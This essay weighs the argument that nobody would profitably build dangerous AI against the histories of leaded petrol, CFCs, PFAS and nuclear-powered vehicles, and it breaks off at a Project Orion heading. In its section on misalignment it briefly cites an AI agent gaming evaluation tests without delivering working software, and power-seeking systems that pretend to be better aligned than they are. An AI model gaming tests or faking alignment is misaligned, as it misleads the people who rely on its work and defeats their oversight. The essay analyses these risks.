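# The argument that nobody would profitably build dangerous AI, tested against history

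## The argument that nobody would build dangerous AI, and how history can test it

The no-incentive argument is that nobody will build harmful artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody stands to gain from it. Customers would refuse a dangerous machine, so its maker would lose money and either fix it or abandon it. Several prominent AI researchers and executives hold some version of this view. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used it in September 2026 to argue against an industry-wide slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). If self-interest already keeps dangerous systems off the market, the case for new laws or for pausing development is much weaker.

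Little in the argument is specific to AI. The same reasoning would apply to a fuel additive, an airliner or a mortgage bond, whose makers did not set out to hurt anyone either. We can therefore test the argument against history by checking whether makers who had no wish to do harm still made and sold harmful products.

### LeCun's statement of the argument

The clearest version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. He and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it does not, against Bengio and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. The Hub, a Canadian publication, interviewed all four beforehand.

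LeCun argued in that interview that customers would turn down a machine that put them at risk, which leaves "no incentive to build dangerous machines, except if you have bad intentions". He did not think people would build dangerous machines through carelessness either. If engineers found that they could not make human-level AI safe, he said, they would not build it, and when a technology turns out not to benefit humanity, "we just stop". He had said much the same in Paris nine days before the debate, adding that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). In October 2026 he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

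The argument assumes that AI will develop gradually, as LeCun expected, rather than in a sudden event. He thought engineers would first build systems considerably less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), switch them off when necessary, and make them smarter step by step. He also argued that human-level AI cannot simply emerge, because somebody has to build it, and that whoever builds it can choose to build it safely. He compared AI to the turbojet, and cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, as examples of restraint.

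LeCun expected making AI safe to be a "difficult, arduous engineering project". He called the language models of the day, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that they would disappear within five years, by the middle of 2028. Winning that bet would not show that danger alone had driven developers away, because he expected the replacements to reason and plan better as well as be easier to control.

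The exception for people with bad intentions is real, and LeCun addressed it separately. He argued that good people are more numerous and better funded, and will have the more powerful AI. That claim is about deliberate misuse and is independent of the no-incentive argument, so either could be wrong without the other being wrong.

### From "nobody wants it" to "nobody will build it"

"No incentive to build dangerous machines" can mean two things. The weak claim is that nobody wants a machine because it is dangerous. This is very plausible, and LeCun's opponents in Toronto had no need to deny it. The strong claim is that nobody will build a machine that is in fact dangerous, which does not follow from the weak one. For example, people buy heaters with bad wiring because they want cheap warmth, and shops stock them because they sell, so the heaters cause fires even though nobody wants a fire.

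Tegmark gave a similar example in his interview with The Hub. Humans who cut down rainforest to make money drove some of the species there extinct, more or less as a by-product. The weak claim is true of the loggers, but that did not protect the species.

LeCun needs the strong claim because the motion was about whether AI poses a threat, not whether anybody wants one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher on the opposite side of the question, read him this way in the discussion under *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*. Byrnes took LeCun to think that normal human behaviour and institutions will prevent extinction even without activists, laws or research. That probably overstates the position a little, given what LeCun said about arduous engineering. A fairer reading is that he expects self-interest to be enough to get the engineering done.

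The gap between the two claims matters most for misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues something its developer or user did not intend. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) gives the example of a firm that asks an AI agent for software, and the agent works on passing the evaluation tests without delivering software that does the job. The firm's owner did not want that and gains nothing from it. Bengio told The Hub that it is very hard to get a machine to do what people intend, however they write the instruction down. If he is right, a developer's intentions are poor evidence of how the system will turn out. A misaligned system may still sell. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems that would seek power in unintended ways once in use but are "superficially attractive to deploy", perhaps because they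 pretend to be better aligned than they are.

### The four premises

To get from the weak claim to the strong one, the argument needs four premises:

1. A harmful system is bad for its maker.
2. The maker learns of the harm in time.
3. Whoever decides bears enough of the cost to stop.
4. No one else goes ahead instead.

A little arithmetic shows why it needs all of them. Suppose a firm will gain G by releasing a product that might do harm worth H. The firm puts the probability of that harm at p, and a share s of the harm comes back to whoever takes the decision, as lost sales, damages or injury. If the decision-maker is purely self-interested, he or she holds back only when

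p × s × H > G.

The first premise means that s is above zero. The second requires p to be roughly right while there is still time to act. The third requires s to be large enough to change the decision, and the fourth requires the inequality to hold for everyone able to build the AI.

Suppose a project would earn a firm $2 million but might cause $100 million in harm. If the firm puts the chance of harm at 10% and would have to pay for all of it, its expected loss is $10 million and it stops. If it would have to pay for only a twentieth of the harm, its expected loss is $500,000 and it goes ahead. If it would have to pay for all of the harm but wrongly believes the chance is 1%, it expects to lose $1 million and also goes ahead. The firm is neither malicious nor irrational in any of these cases.

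If ten firms could build the product and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is about 35%. Real firms don't decide independently. They see much of the same evidence, which makes it more likely that all of them hold back. But each firm that drops out leaves more of the market to the others, which raises their gain from going ahead.

The premise that a harmful system is bad for its maker seems plausible when buyers can see the danger, but often they can't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the ways AI could do harm, observes that customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is and may care more about features and performance.

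Learning in time depends heavily on whether the harm is traceable, meaning that people can soon link it to the product and the maker that caused it. If forty wedding guests fall ill the morning after eating oysters, they will know to blame the caterer. But if the same caterer's salty cooking gives some regular customers heart disease at sixty, they are unlikely to connect the two. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

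The premise about bearing the cost is much stronger than the premise that harm is bad for the maker. A lawsuit in fifteen years is bad for a company but may not concern the manager who collects a bonus this year. Much harm is also an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity causing it, as when one household's late party keeps the whole street awake. A similar problem can arise between firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that the supplier of an underlying language model may invest too little in safety because it does not capture the full benefit.

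In some industries, makers do suffer losses when their products cause harm. Drug companies compete hard and are in a hurry, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds that they rarely race to cut corners on safety. It attributes this to three pressures: regulators can refuse a drug, courts can impose enormous damages, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. The first two come from law. Tegmark told The Hub that drug companies had also once asked the public to trust them, and that strict regulation came after medicines had killed people. This is a problem for anyone who uses the no-incentive argument to show that laws are unnecessary. Zuckerberg's version is more careful, since he counts liability along with competition among the reasons AI companies already have to act on safety, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026).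 His version therefore depends on how good the liability law is.

LeCun said least about rivals. "We just stop" treats all developers as a single decision-maker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, explains that developers, firms or states may all value safety and still accept risks they would rather avoid, because each expects to fall behind if it slows down. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, and that liability, coordination or the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. The premise can therefore hold, but it needs more than one developer's reluctance to build something dangerous.

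### Three ways to do harm without wanting to

Harm that nobody wants can arise as a side effect, by accident, or through a badly chosen reward, and these possibilities challenge different premises of the argument.

A product with a side effect does what its maker intended and something else too. A wood stove heats the house, which satisfies its owner and manufacturer, but it also fills the street with smoke that makes the neighbours cough. In this case, the premise that whoever decides bears enough of the harm fails. If the resulting disease takes twenty years to appear, the premise about learning in time fails too.

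An accident is different because the product does something that nobody intended, and the harm often reaches the customer first and the maker soon after. A car company whose brakes fail loses sales, pays damages and may have to recall the car. The harmful product is plainly bad for its maker, but the maker finds out too late. A defender of the argument can reply that the incentive still works after a delay, because the company learns from the failure and makes the next model safer. That reply is good for brakes, but it becomes weaker as the first accident gets bigger, and it fails for a threat to human survival. The argument therefore depends heavily on LeCun's expectation that AI will improve gradually enough for people to catch the failures while they are small.

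A badly chosen reward begins with a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what somebody wants. Parents want their children to learn, and exam results are the proxy. A school whose funding depends on those results may drill its pupils on old papers, and the results will rise whether or not the children understand more. The same can happen when a machine is rewarded. This again weakens the premise that the maker learns in time, and it is worse than an accident in this respect because the figures the maker watches keep improving. It can also weaken the premise that harm is bad for the maker, if revenue follows the measure and the damage falls on others. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), an experimental study of language models competing for sales, votes and attention online, starts from this worry. Firms have clear reasons to make their models more persuasive, while the harm from deceptive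 sales pitches and disinformation typically falls on the public.

Unlike the other premises, the one about rivals fails when one maker withdraws a product, for whatever reason, and another takes over the customers. A side effect, an accident or a bad reward does not break it directly.

### Five questions for each case

To find out which premises held and which gave way, one can ask the same five questions of every historical case:

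1. What did the maker believe at launch?
2. Who bore the harm?
3. How soon, and how traceably, did the harm show?
4. What did the maker gain by continuing?
5. What ended it?

The maker's beliefs at launch show whether it knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. Better testing might rescue the argument if most makers did not know, but it would not if many did. Who bore the harm and what the maker gained give rough values for s and G in the inequality above. How quickly the harm appeared and how easily it could be traced indicate whether p could have been accurate in time.

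The most informative detail is probably why the firm stopped selling the product. LeCun's prediction holds if the firm withdrew it because customers had stopped buying it, but not if the firm fought a government ban and kept selling until the ban took effect. Many cases will fall in between, as when a company voluntarily gives up a product a few months before a law would have forced it to, and in those cases the order of events matters a great deal.

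Cases chosen because they went wrong can show that makers' self-interest sometimes fails to prevent harm they didn't want, and how it fails, but they cannot by themselves show how often. A fair test also needs the best cases for the argument, in which builders held back from something dangerous. For each of these, the question is whether the danger stopped them or whether the project would have ended anyway because it was too expensive or had a better competitor.

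## Leaded petrol, CFCs and PFAS since 1921: harm that fell on other people

Leaded petrol, CFCs and PFAS all made a great deal of money, and none of their makers set out to hurt anyone. But the makers differed widely in what they knew about the dangers. General Motors (GM) put a known poison into petrol. The makers of CFCs, gases once common in fridges and spray cans, had good reason to think them safe. 3M and DuPont had been selling PFAS, chemicals used to make non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics, for years when their own scientists found signs of harm.

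Ignorance is not the only problem with the no-incentive argument, because the makers who knew most about the harm did not stop soonest. CFCs were given up fastest; their largest producer announced, fourteen years after the first published warning, that it would stop making them. 3M took about thirty years to give up its best-known PFAS after the first clear internal warnings. Leaded petrol lasted more than sixty years in the United States after scientists first objected to it.

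### Leaded petrol

Early petrol engines were prone to knock, in which fuel ignites too soon in the cylinder, wasting power and damaging the engine. On 9 December 1921 a team under Thomas Midgley at GM's research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented it. According to *Ethyl*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the product, the laboratory had also found other cures, at least one of which was technically better. But lead was cheap, at a penny per gallon of petrol treated.

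GM knew that petrol containing 10–20% ethyl alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol did, and that blends with benzene also worked. Midgley wrote in a 1922 engineering paper that both had been "known for some time", and in a memo that year he called alcohol the "fuel of the future". DuPont, which part-owned GM and manufactured the lead additive, recorded in a 1936 legal history that GM had wanted lead partly as a stopgap. GM expected oil to run short in about twenty-five years, when the high-compression engines that lead made possible could switch to alcohol. The shortage never came, and lead was too profitable to give up. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

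The companies publicly denied that any alternative existed. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Five months later, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol. Some historians continued to believe the companies' denial into the 1980s. General Motors Institute released about eighty boxes of the laboratory's correspondence only in 1991, as *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* explains.

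Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", as Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). Clark reported that making the additive had already caused several serious poisonings, and he expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The official whose division would have investigated replied that a study might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. That December, before sales began on 1 February 1923, the Surgeon General asked DuPont about safety. Midgley answered that the companies had considered the question seriously and had no experimental data, but were confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

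The companies' belief at launch was therefore a guess, though not an absurd one, since a few grams in a gallon is very dilute. With $36 million a year at stake, they had reason not to look into it too closely. GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the effects of exhaust fumes on animals, but the terms made the study hard to trust. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up to sell the additive, had obtained the right to approve the findings before publication. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case newspapers obtained the letters.

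The workers who made the additive were harmed first. Five of the 49 people who worked on tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died between 26 and 30 October 1924, and 35 fell ill with tremors, palsies and hallucinations. Counts of deaths at GM's Dayton site and DuPont's Deepwater plant in those years range from six to twelve. Newspapers covered Bayway daily, and New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel. Kettering later recalled that the directors were "in a blue funk over the whole thing".

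On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought more than a hundred industry and health representatives to Washington to discuss leaded petrol. Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and argued that the deaths of some animals in experiments were not reason enough for the country to give up such a saving of petrol. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on lead poisoning, thought the danger to the public mattered more than the danger in the plants. She argued that a company might manage the risk inside its own plant, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had correctly predicted in a speech a month earlier that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th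 Century* quotes the speech.

At the end of the conference Ethyl suspended sales until a committee of medical experts could report. In the seven months it had, the committee compared 252 men in Ohio, most of them drivers and garage workers, some of whom had worked with leaded petrol for about two years. It concluded in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. A study of that kind could detect fairly quick poisoning in adults but had no chance of detecting slow damage to children. The committee more or less acknowledged this when it warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed, and Congress never funded the research.

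For the next forty years the lead industry paid for most of the research. Its chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, was both Ethyl's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati. He argued that human bodies had always contained some lead and could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold. His experiments put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, whereas American doctors now follow up a child at 3.5.

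The challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and found that lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, called him "woefully ignorant". Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, after allowing for social background. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a health-based limit in 1972, the official who drafted it struggled to find scientists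 who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 among those born between 1966 and 1970. They used national blood surveys from 1976 onwards, modelled earlier blood levels from annual sales of leaded petrol, and converted lead levels into lost IQ using a pooled international study of children. The figures cover lead from every source, although petrol was the largest from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The same researchers have since applied the method to mental illness, as Duke Today reported in *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024).

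A loss of six IQ points is large across a generation but very hard to notice in one child, so no parent could have traced a child's school report back to Ethyl. The harm also reached people who had not bought the fuel, because wind and rain carry lead particles across borders (Type Investigations, 2000).

The makers of leaded petrol gained enormously from continuing to sell it, with profits in the billions by the 1950s. It ended in the United States because of a law aimed at other pollutants, the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM preferred to meet that requirement with catalytic converters, but lead ruins the platinum inside them. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it had little reason to oppose removing lead from petrol. Ethyl sued when the EPA ordered a gradual reduction in 1973, won the first round, and lost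 on appeal in 1976. The permitted amount fell to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986, and the law banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

Octel, which made the lead additive, was still defending it in New Zealand in the 1990s with advertisements that called lead "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar, and salt", according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

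### CFCs

By the late 1920s GM wanted a safer refrigerant and asked Midgley to find one. Fridges then ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which are toxic, or on butane, which is flammable. Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* reports that Midgley came back within three days with dichlorodifluoromethane, the first chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC. At the American Chemical Society's meeting in 1930 he inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

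His display with CFCs was honest, unlike the one with lead. CFCs were safer for anyone with a fridge in the kitchen. DuPont sold them as Freon, which had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, and annual sales of spray cans using CFCs had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. A cautious company in 1930 would have tested for toxicity, flammability and corrosion, and CFCs would have passed.

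The trouble came from the property that made them safe. CFCs hardly react with anything, so almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured them in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to them. Their answer, published in *Nature* in 1974 as *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, was that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock off a chlorine atom:

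CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide this produces meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the last two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and free the chlorine atom to start again. The chlorine is a catalyst, meaning that it drives the reaction without being used up. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a summary from Columbia University, so a fairly small amount of CFC could affect the whole planet. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops, so damage to the layer would harm everyone, including people who had never owned a fridge.

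DuPont then had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), which draws partly on interviews with DuPont officials, the company pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. DuPont and other producers funded $3–5 million of academic research, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

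In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other big firms followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk before any federal ban. This is the best evidence in the history of these chemicals for LeCun's prediction that customers turn down a dangerous product. The firms switched because the danger was front-page news and other propellants were available. CFCs were harder to replace in fridges, car air conditioners and insulating foam. By the mid-1980s growth in those uses had more than made up for the CFCs no longer used in American spray cans, and European producers had kept selling CFCs for aerosols throughout. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and its domestic rivals lost about 20% of the world market through the American retreat from aerosols.

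DuPont also let its search for CFC substitutes lapse. It had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, as Dialogue Earth notes. But the substitutes were more expensive, and customers would not pay extra while CFCs were still on sale. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, from earlier predictions several times as large. With the science looking less alarming and the Reagan administration unsympathetic to regulation, DuPont stopped funding the search.

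In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Existing models had predicted only a slow decline over many decades. Scientists could not yet say whether chlorine was responsible, but the ozone hole alarmed people far more than a gradual decline had, and American officials began talking about immediate cuts of 85%.

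Meanwhile, DuPont's interests had been changing. Overcapacity after the loss of the aerosol market had kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade, so CFCs were no longer very profitable. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the engineering to make them, but they would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the available models and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

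The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required producers to halve output by the end of the century. Soon afterwards, aircraft over Antarctica detected the chlorine monoxide that Molina and Rowland's mechanism predicts. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere too, and within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000. The Protocol eventually stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

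DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its managers told Congress that in the week of the 1988 decision nobody had once discussed the financial effect. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had made its commercial choice two years earlier, when it moved towards substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise thinks that the usual story, in which regulation forces companies to invent, leaves out how much their control of technology shapes the regulation. Each explanation needs the other, because DuPont had a substitute in hand from 1976 but did little with it until a ban was in sight, and governments would have found a ban much harder to agree without the substitutes. DuPont's windfall was smaller than it had hoped, because electronics firms switched to washing circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped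 washing them, and Congress taxed the extra profit on CFCs.

### PFAS

PFAS, short for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a family of more than 12,000 chemicals that repel oil and water and withstand heat. Companies have sold them since the 1940s. 3M used them in Scotchgard, a fabric protector, and DuPont in Teflon. PFAS barely break down in the environment or the body. The two best-studied are PFOS and PFOA, which the companies called C8.

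For decades most scientists considered PFAS biologically inert, as CFCs had seemed to be. Unlike the makers of CFCs, the manufacturers of PFAS found out otherwise and did not tell anyone. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal documents, dated 1961 to 2006, with everything published on the toxicity of PFAS over the same period. The lawyer Robert Bilott obtained the documents while suing DuPont.

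In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology found that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a closely related salt, and both died within two days. 3M, which manufactured C8 and shared its research with DuPont, found PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s, according to the review *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*.

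In 1978 DuPont's occupational physician was "disturbed" to see borderline liver results in 60% of 31 employees who worked with C8. The company had blood samples re-examined at two laboratories that defined "normal" differently, adopted the more permissive range, and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. In a survey of eight pregnancies among exposed workers, two babies had eye or facial defects. A 1981 rat study attributed eye defects in the foetuses to C8.

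Two cases in eight pregnancies prove little by themselves, and 39 documents from a lawsuit are an incomplete record of what the two companies thought. DuPont's response to the pregnancies is easier to interpret. It moved women away from C8, described this to staff as a precaution, and told them in April 1981 that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". A communications memo it had shared with 3M the year before compared the chemical's toxicity to that of table salt, much as Octel would later do for lead. By 1990 DuPont had linked C8 to testicular tumours in rats. In 1991 it decided it did not need to notify the EPA, and drafted a press release denying any known ill effects in people at the levels detected. An internal report in 1994 recommended evaluating less toxic replacements.

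Gaber and colleagues describe 3M and DuPont's approach to PFAS as the production of silence, in contrast to the manufacture of doubt. The lead industry used a different strategy. Everybody knew that lead was poisonous, so Ethyl needed a scientist to argue that a little of it was harmless. 3M and DuPont had nothing to rebut, because hardly anybody else was studying PFAS. Researchers had published only 66 papers on PFAS toxicity before 1980.

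PFOA and PFOS reached most of the population, and more than 90% of pregnant women in the United States still have them in their bodies. People could trace the contamination to a manufacturer only because one family sued. The Tennants, who owned land near DuPont's Washington Works in West Virginia, filed their case in 1998. It established that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of PFOA-laced sludge, which had got into local water. The settlement of a second lawsuit, over drinking water, required DuPont to pay for an independent scientific panel. From 2011, about forty years after Haskell's warning, the panel linked PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

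DuPont had strong reasons to keep using PFOA, since products that depended on it brought in about $1 billion a year. In 2005 the company agreed to pay $10.25 million and fund $6.2 million of environmental projects to settle the EPA's claim that it had withheld information. The penalty was the largest civil penalty under American environmental law at the time, yet the whole settlement came to less than a week's revenue from those products. Compensation cost more. By 2017 DuPont and its former chemicals division, Chemours, had agreed to pay $670.7 million to more than 3,500 people, or roughly $190,000 each.

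3M acted first, announcing in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. An in-house lawyer at DuPont wrote in an email that 3M was stopping because PFOS was too persistent and "gets into our blood". 3M also gave up PFOA. DuPont, which had been buying its PFOA from 3M, then began making its own in North Carolina, and American manufacturers did not finish eliminating PFOA until the end of 2015.

The largest settlements came later. In December 2022, with thousands of lawsuits pending, 3M announced that it would stop making PFAS entirely by the end of 2025. Six months later it agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion, while DuPont and two companies that had split from it, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay $1.185 billion. In 2025, 3M agreed to pay New Jersey up to $450 million, and the other three agreed to pay $875 million. 3M had been selling about $1.3 billion of PFAS a year,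 so the water settlement alone equalled about eight years of sales, and by then leaving the business was clearly in the company's own interest.

### Which premises failed

The argument fails for leaded petrol because the people making the decisions did not bear enough of the harm. The 1920s come close to a controlled test of this, because one chemical did two kinds of harm under the same management. The deaths at Bayway were sudden, had an obvious cause and directly threatened sales. The companies stopped production for more than nine months and then improved conditions in the plants. The slow harm to the public cost them nothing, and they carried on for half a century. A 1996 World Bank estimate put the health savings from removing lead at more than ten times the cost of switching to alternatives. If the makers gained roughly as much from continuing as switching would have cost, they would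 have had to bear about a tenth of the harm before stopping became profitable, and they bore far less.

The makers of CFCs did not learn of the harm in time, as the argument assumes they would, and at first nobody was to blame for this. Forty-four years passed between Midgley's candle demonstration and the 1974 paper by Molina and Rowland, two outsiders who found the problem by asking an unusual question. After that, competition made it harder for firms to stop. American firms that gave up aerosols lost business to European ones that did not, and DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol only after assurances that it would give European producers no advantage. The treaty addressed this problem by binding everyone at once. It also made the substitutes worth selling, so the largest producer now stood to lose money by continuing to make CFCs.

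PFAS are the hardest case for the no-incentive argument because the company did learn of the harm in time. DuPont had clear warnings by 1970. But a maker that discovers the harm first can also keep it from becoming traceable, and the longer it does so, the less the harm costs the people in charge. Even if a manager in 1981 had known that 3M would have to pay $10.3 billion in 2023, that sum, discounted at 7% a year, would have been worth about $600 million in 1981, and it would have fallen due long after the manager retired. The liability eventually changed what 3M did, but it came some forty years too late to affect the decision that mattered. When 3M did withdraw from PFOA, it ran into the problem of rivals, because its own customer took over production.

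Midgley went on promoting leaded petrol after lead had made him ill, which counts against the reply that people would stop if the danger were to themselves. In 1923 he took a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. At a press conference in October 1924, while workers from Bayway were still dying, he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and told them he would be taking no chance if he did it every day. He blamed the workers' deaths on carelessness, and perhaps he thought that was the only danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites him in the debate about AI as an engineer who fooled himself.

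## Aircraft and nuclear technology since 1945: when danger did restrain builders

LeCun told The Hub that work on nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion stopped because "it's just too dangerous to have nuclear energy going around everywhere". He meant both radiation and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jet engines were also dangerous, but engineers had made them safe.

He is mostly right about jets, half right about Project Orion and wrong about cars. The strongest evidence for the no-incentive argument is nuclear power, which he left out. In the 1950s American manufacturers and insurers refused to bear the full risk of an accident at a power station, and the industry grew only after Congress limited what they would have to pay.

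### Nuclear cars and aircraft

No carmaker ever had a working nuclear car to abandon. Ford unveiled its Nucleon in February 1958 as a three-eighths-scale model with no engine. The company said the design assumed that reactors and their shielding would one day become smaller and lighter. The Henry Ford museum's entry for the brochure, *Nucleon, a Glimpse into an Atomic-Powered Future* (1958), calls the car more a public relations exercise than serious research. Studebaker-Packard's Astral, shown the same year, was full-size but also had no motor. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Visions of Nuclear-Powered Cars Captivated Cold War America*, nobody had a reactor small enough for a car, and enough shielding to protect the passengers would have brought the weight to at least 50 tons, more than 25 times that of an average car.

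LeCun could fairly reply that heavy shielding is a safety problem. J. T. Thornber, one of Britain's wartime nuclear researchers, took that view in Autocar in 1945, writing that a nuclear car was technically possible and that the difficulties mainly concerned the dangerous materials. A car without shielding would have been far lighter but would have irradiated the driver, so danger is part of the reason nuclear cars were impractical. They are still a weak test of the argument, because no manufacturer had to choose between a safe car and a profitable one.

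Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1.04 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered military plane, according to the General Accounting Office, which audited the programme for Congress. According to Physics World's *Nuclear-powered transport*, a converted B-36 bomber carried a working reactor on 47 flights between 1955 and 1957. Ordinary engines powered the plane, and no American aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

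The danger of a crash hindered the American programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programme, agreed that the Air Force could build a flight-test base at the AEC's reactor station in Idaho. The Air Force spent about $780,000 on plans and designs. But as the AEC learned more about what a crash might do, it reconsidered, and in December 1958 the commissioners unanimously refused to allow flight tests at any AEC site. The programme continued anyway. A government committee had already suggested a base on the coast or an island, and in 1960 the Pentagon was still aiming for a flight in the mid-1960s.

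President John F. Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme on 28 March 1961, in a message to Congress about the defence budget. He wrote that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. He did not mention danger. The Pentagon's research director had complained in 1959 that, after spending some $900 million, the programme was still at least four years from a reactor and engine that could "just barely fly". By then missiles could do much of a bomber's work, and Kennedy's message expanded the missile force. The contractors did not want to stop, and Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from several of them.

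The Soviet Union's nuclear bomber may be a better example for LeCun than either of his own. Physics World reports that the Soviets soon abandoned a plan to adapt the Tupolev Tu-95 because the radiation was hazardous to the crew and shielding them was difficult.

### Project Orion

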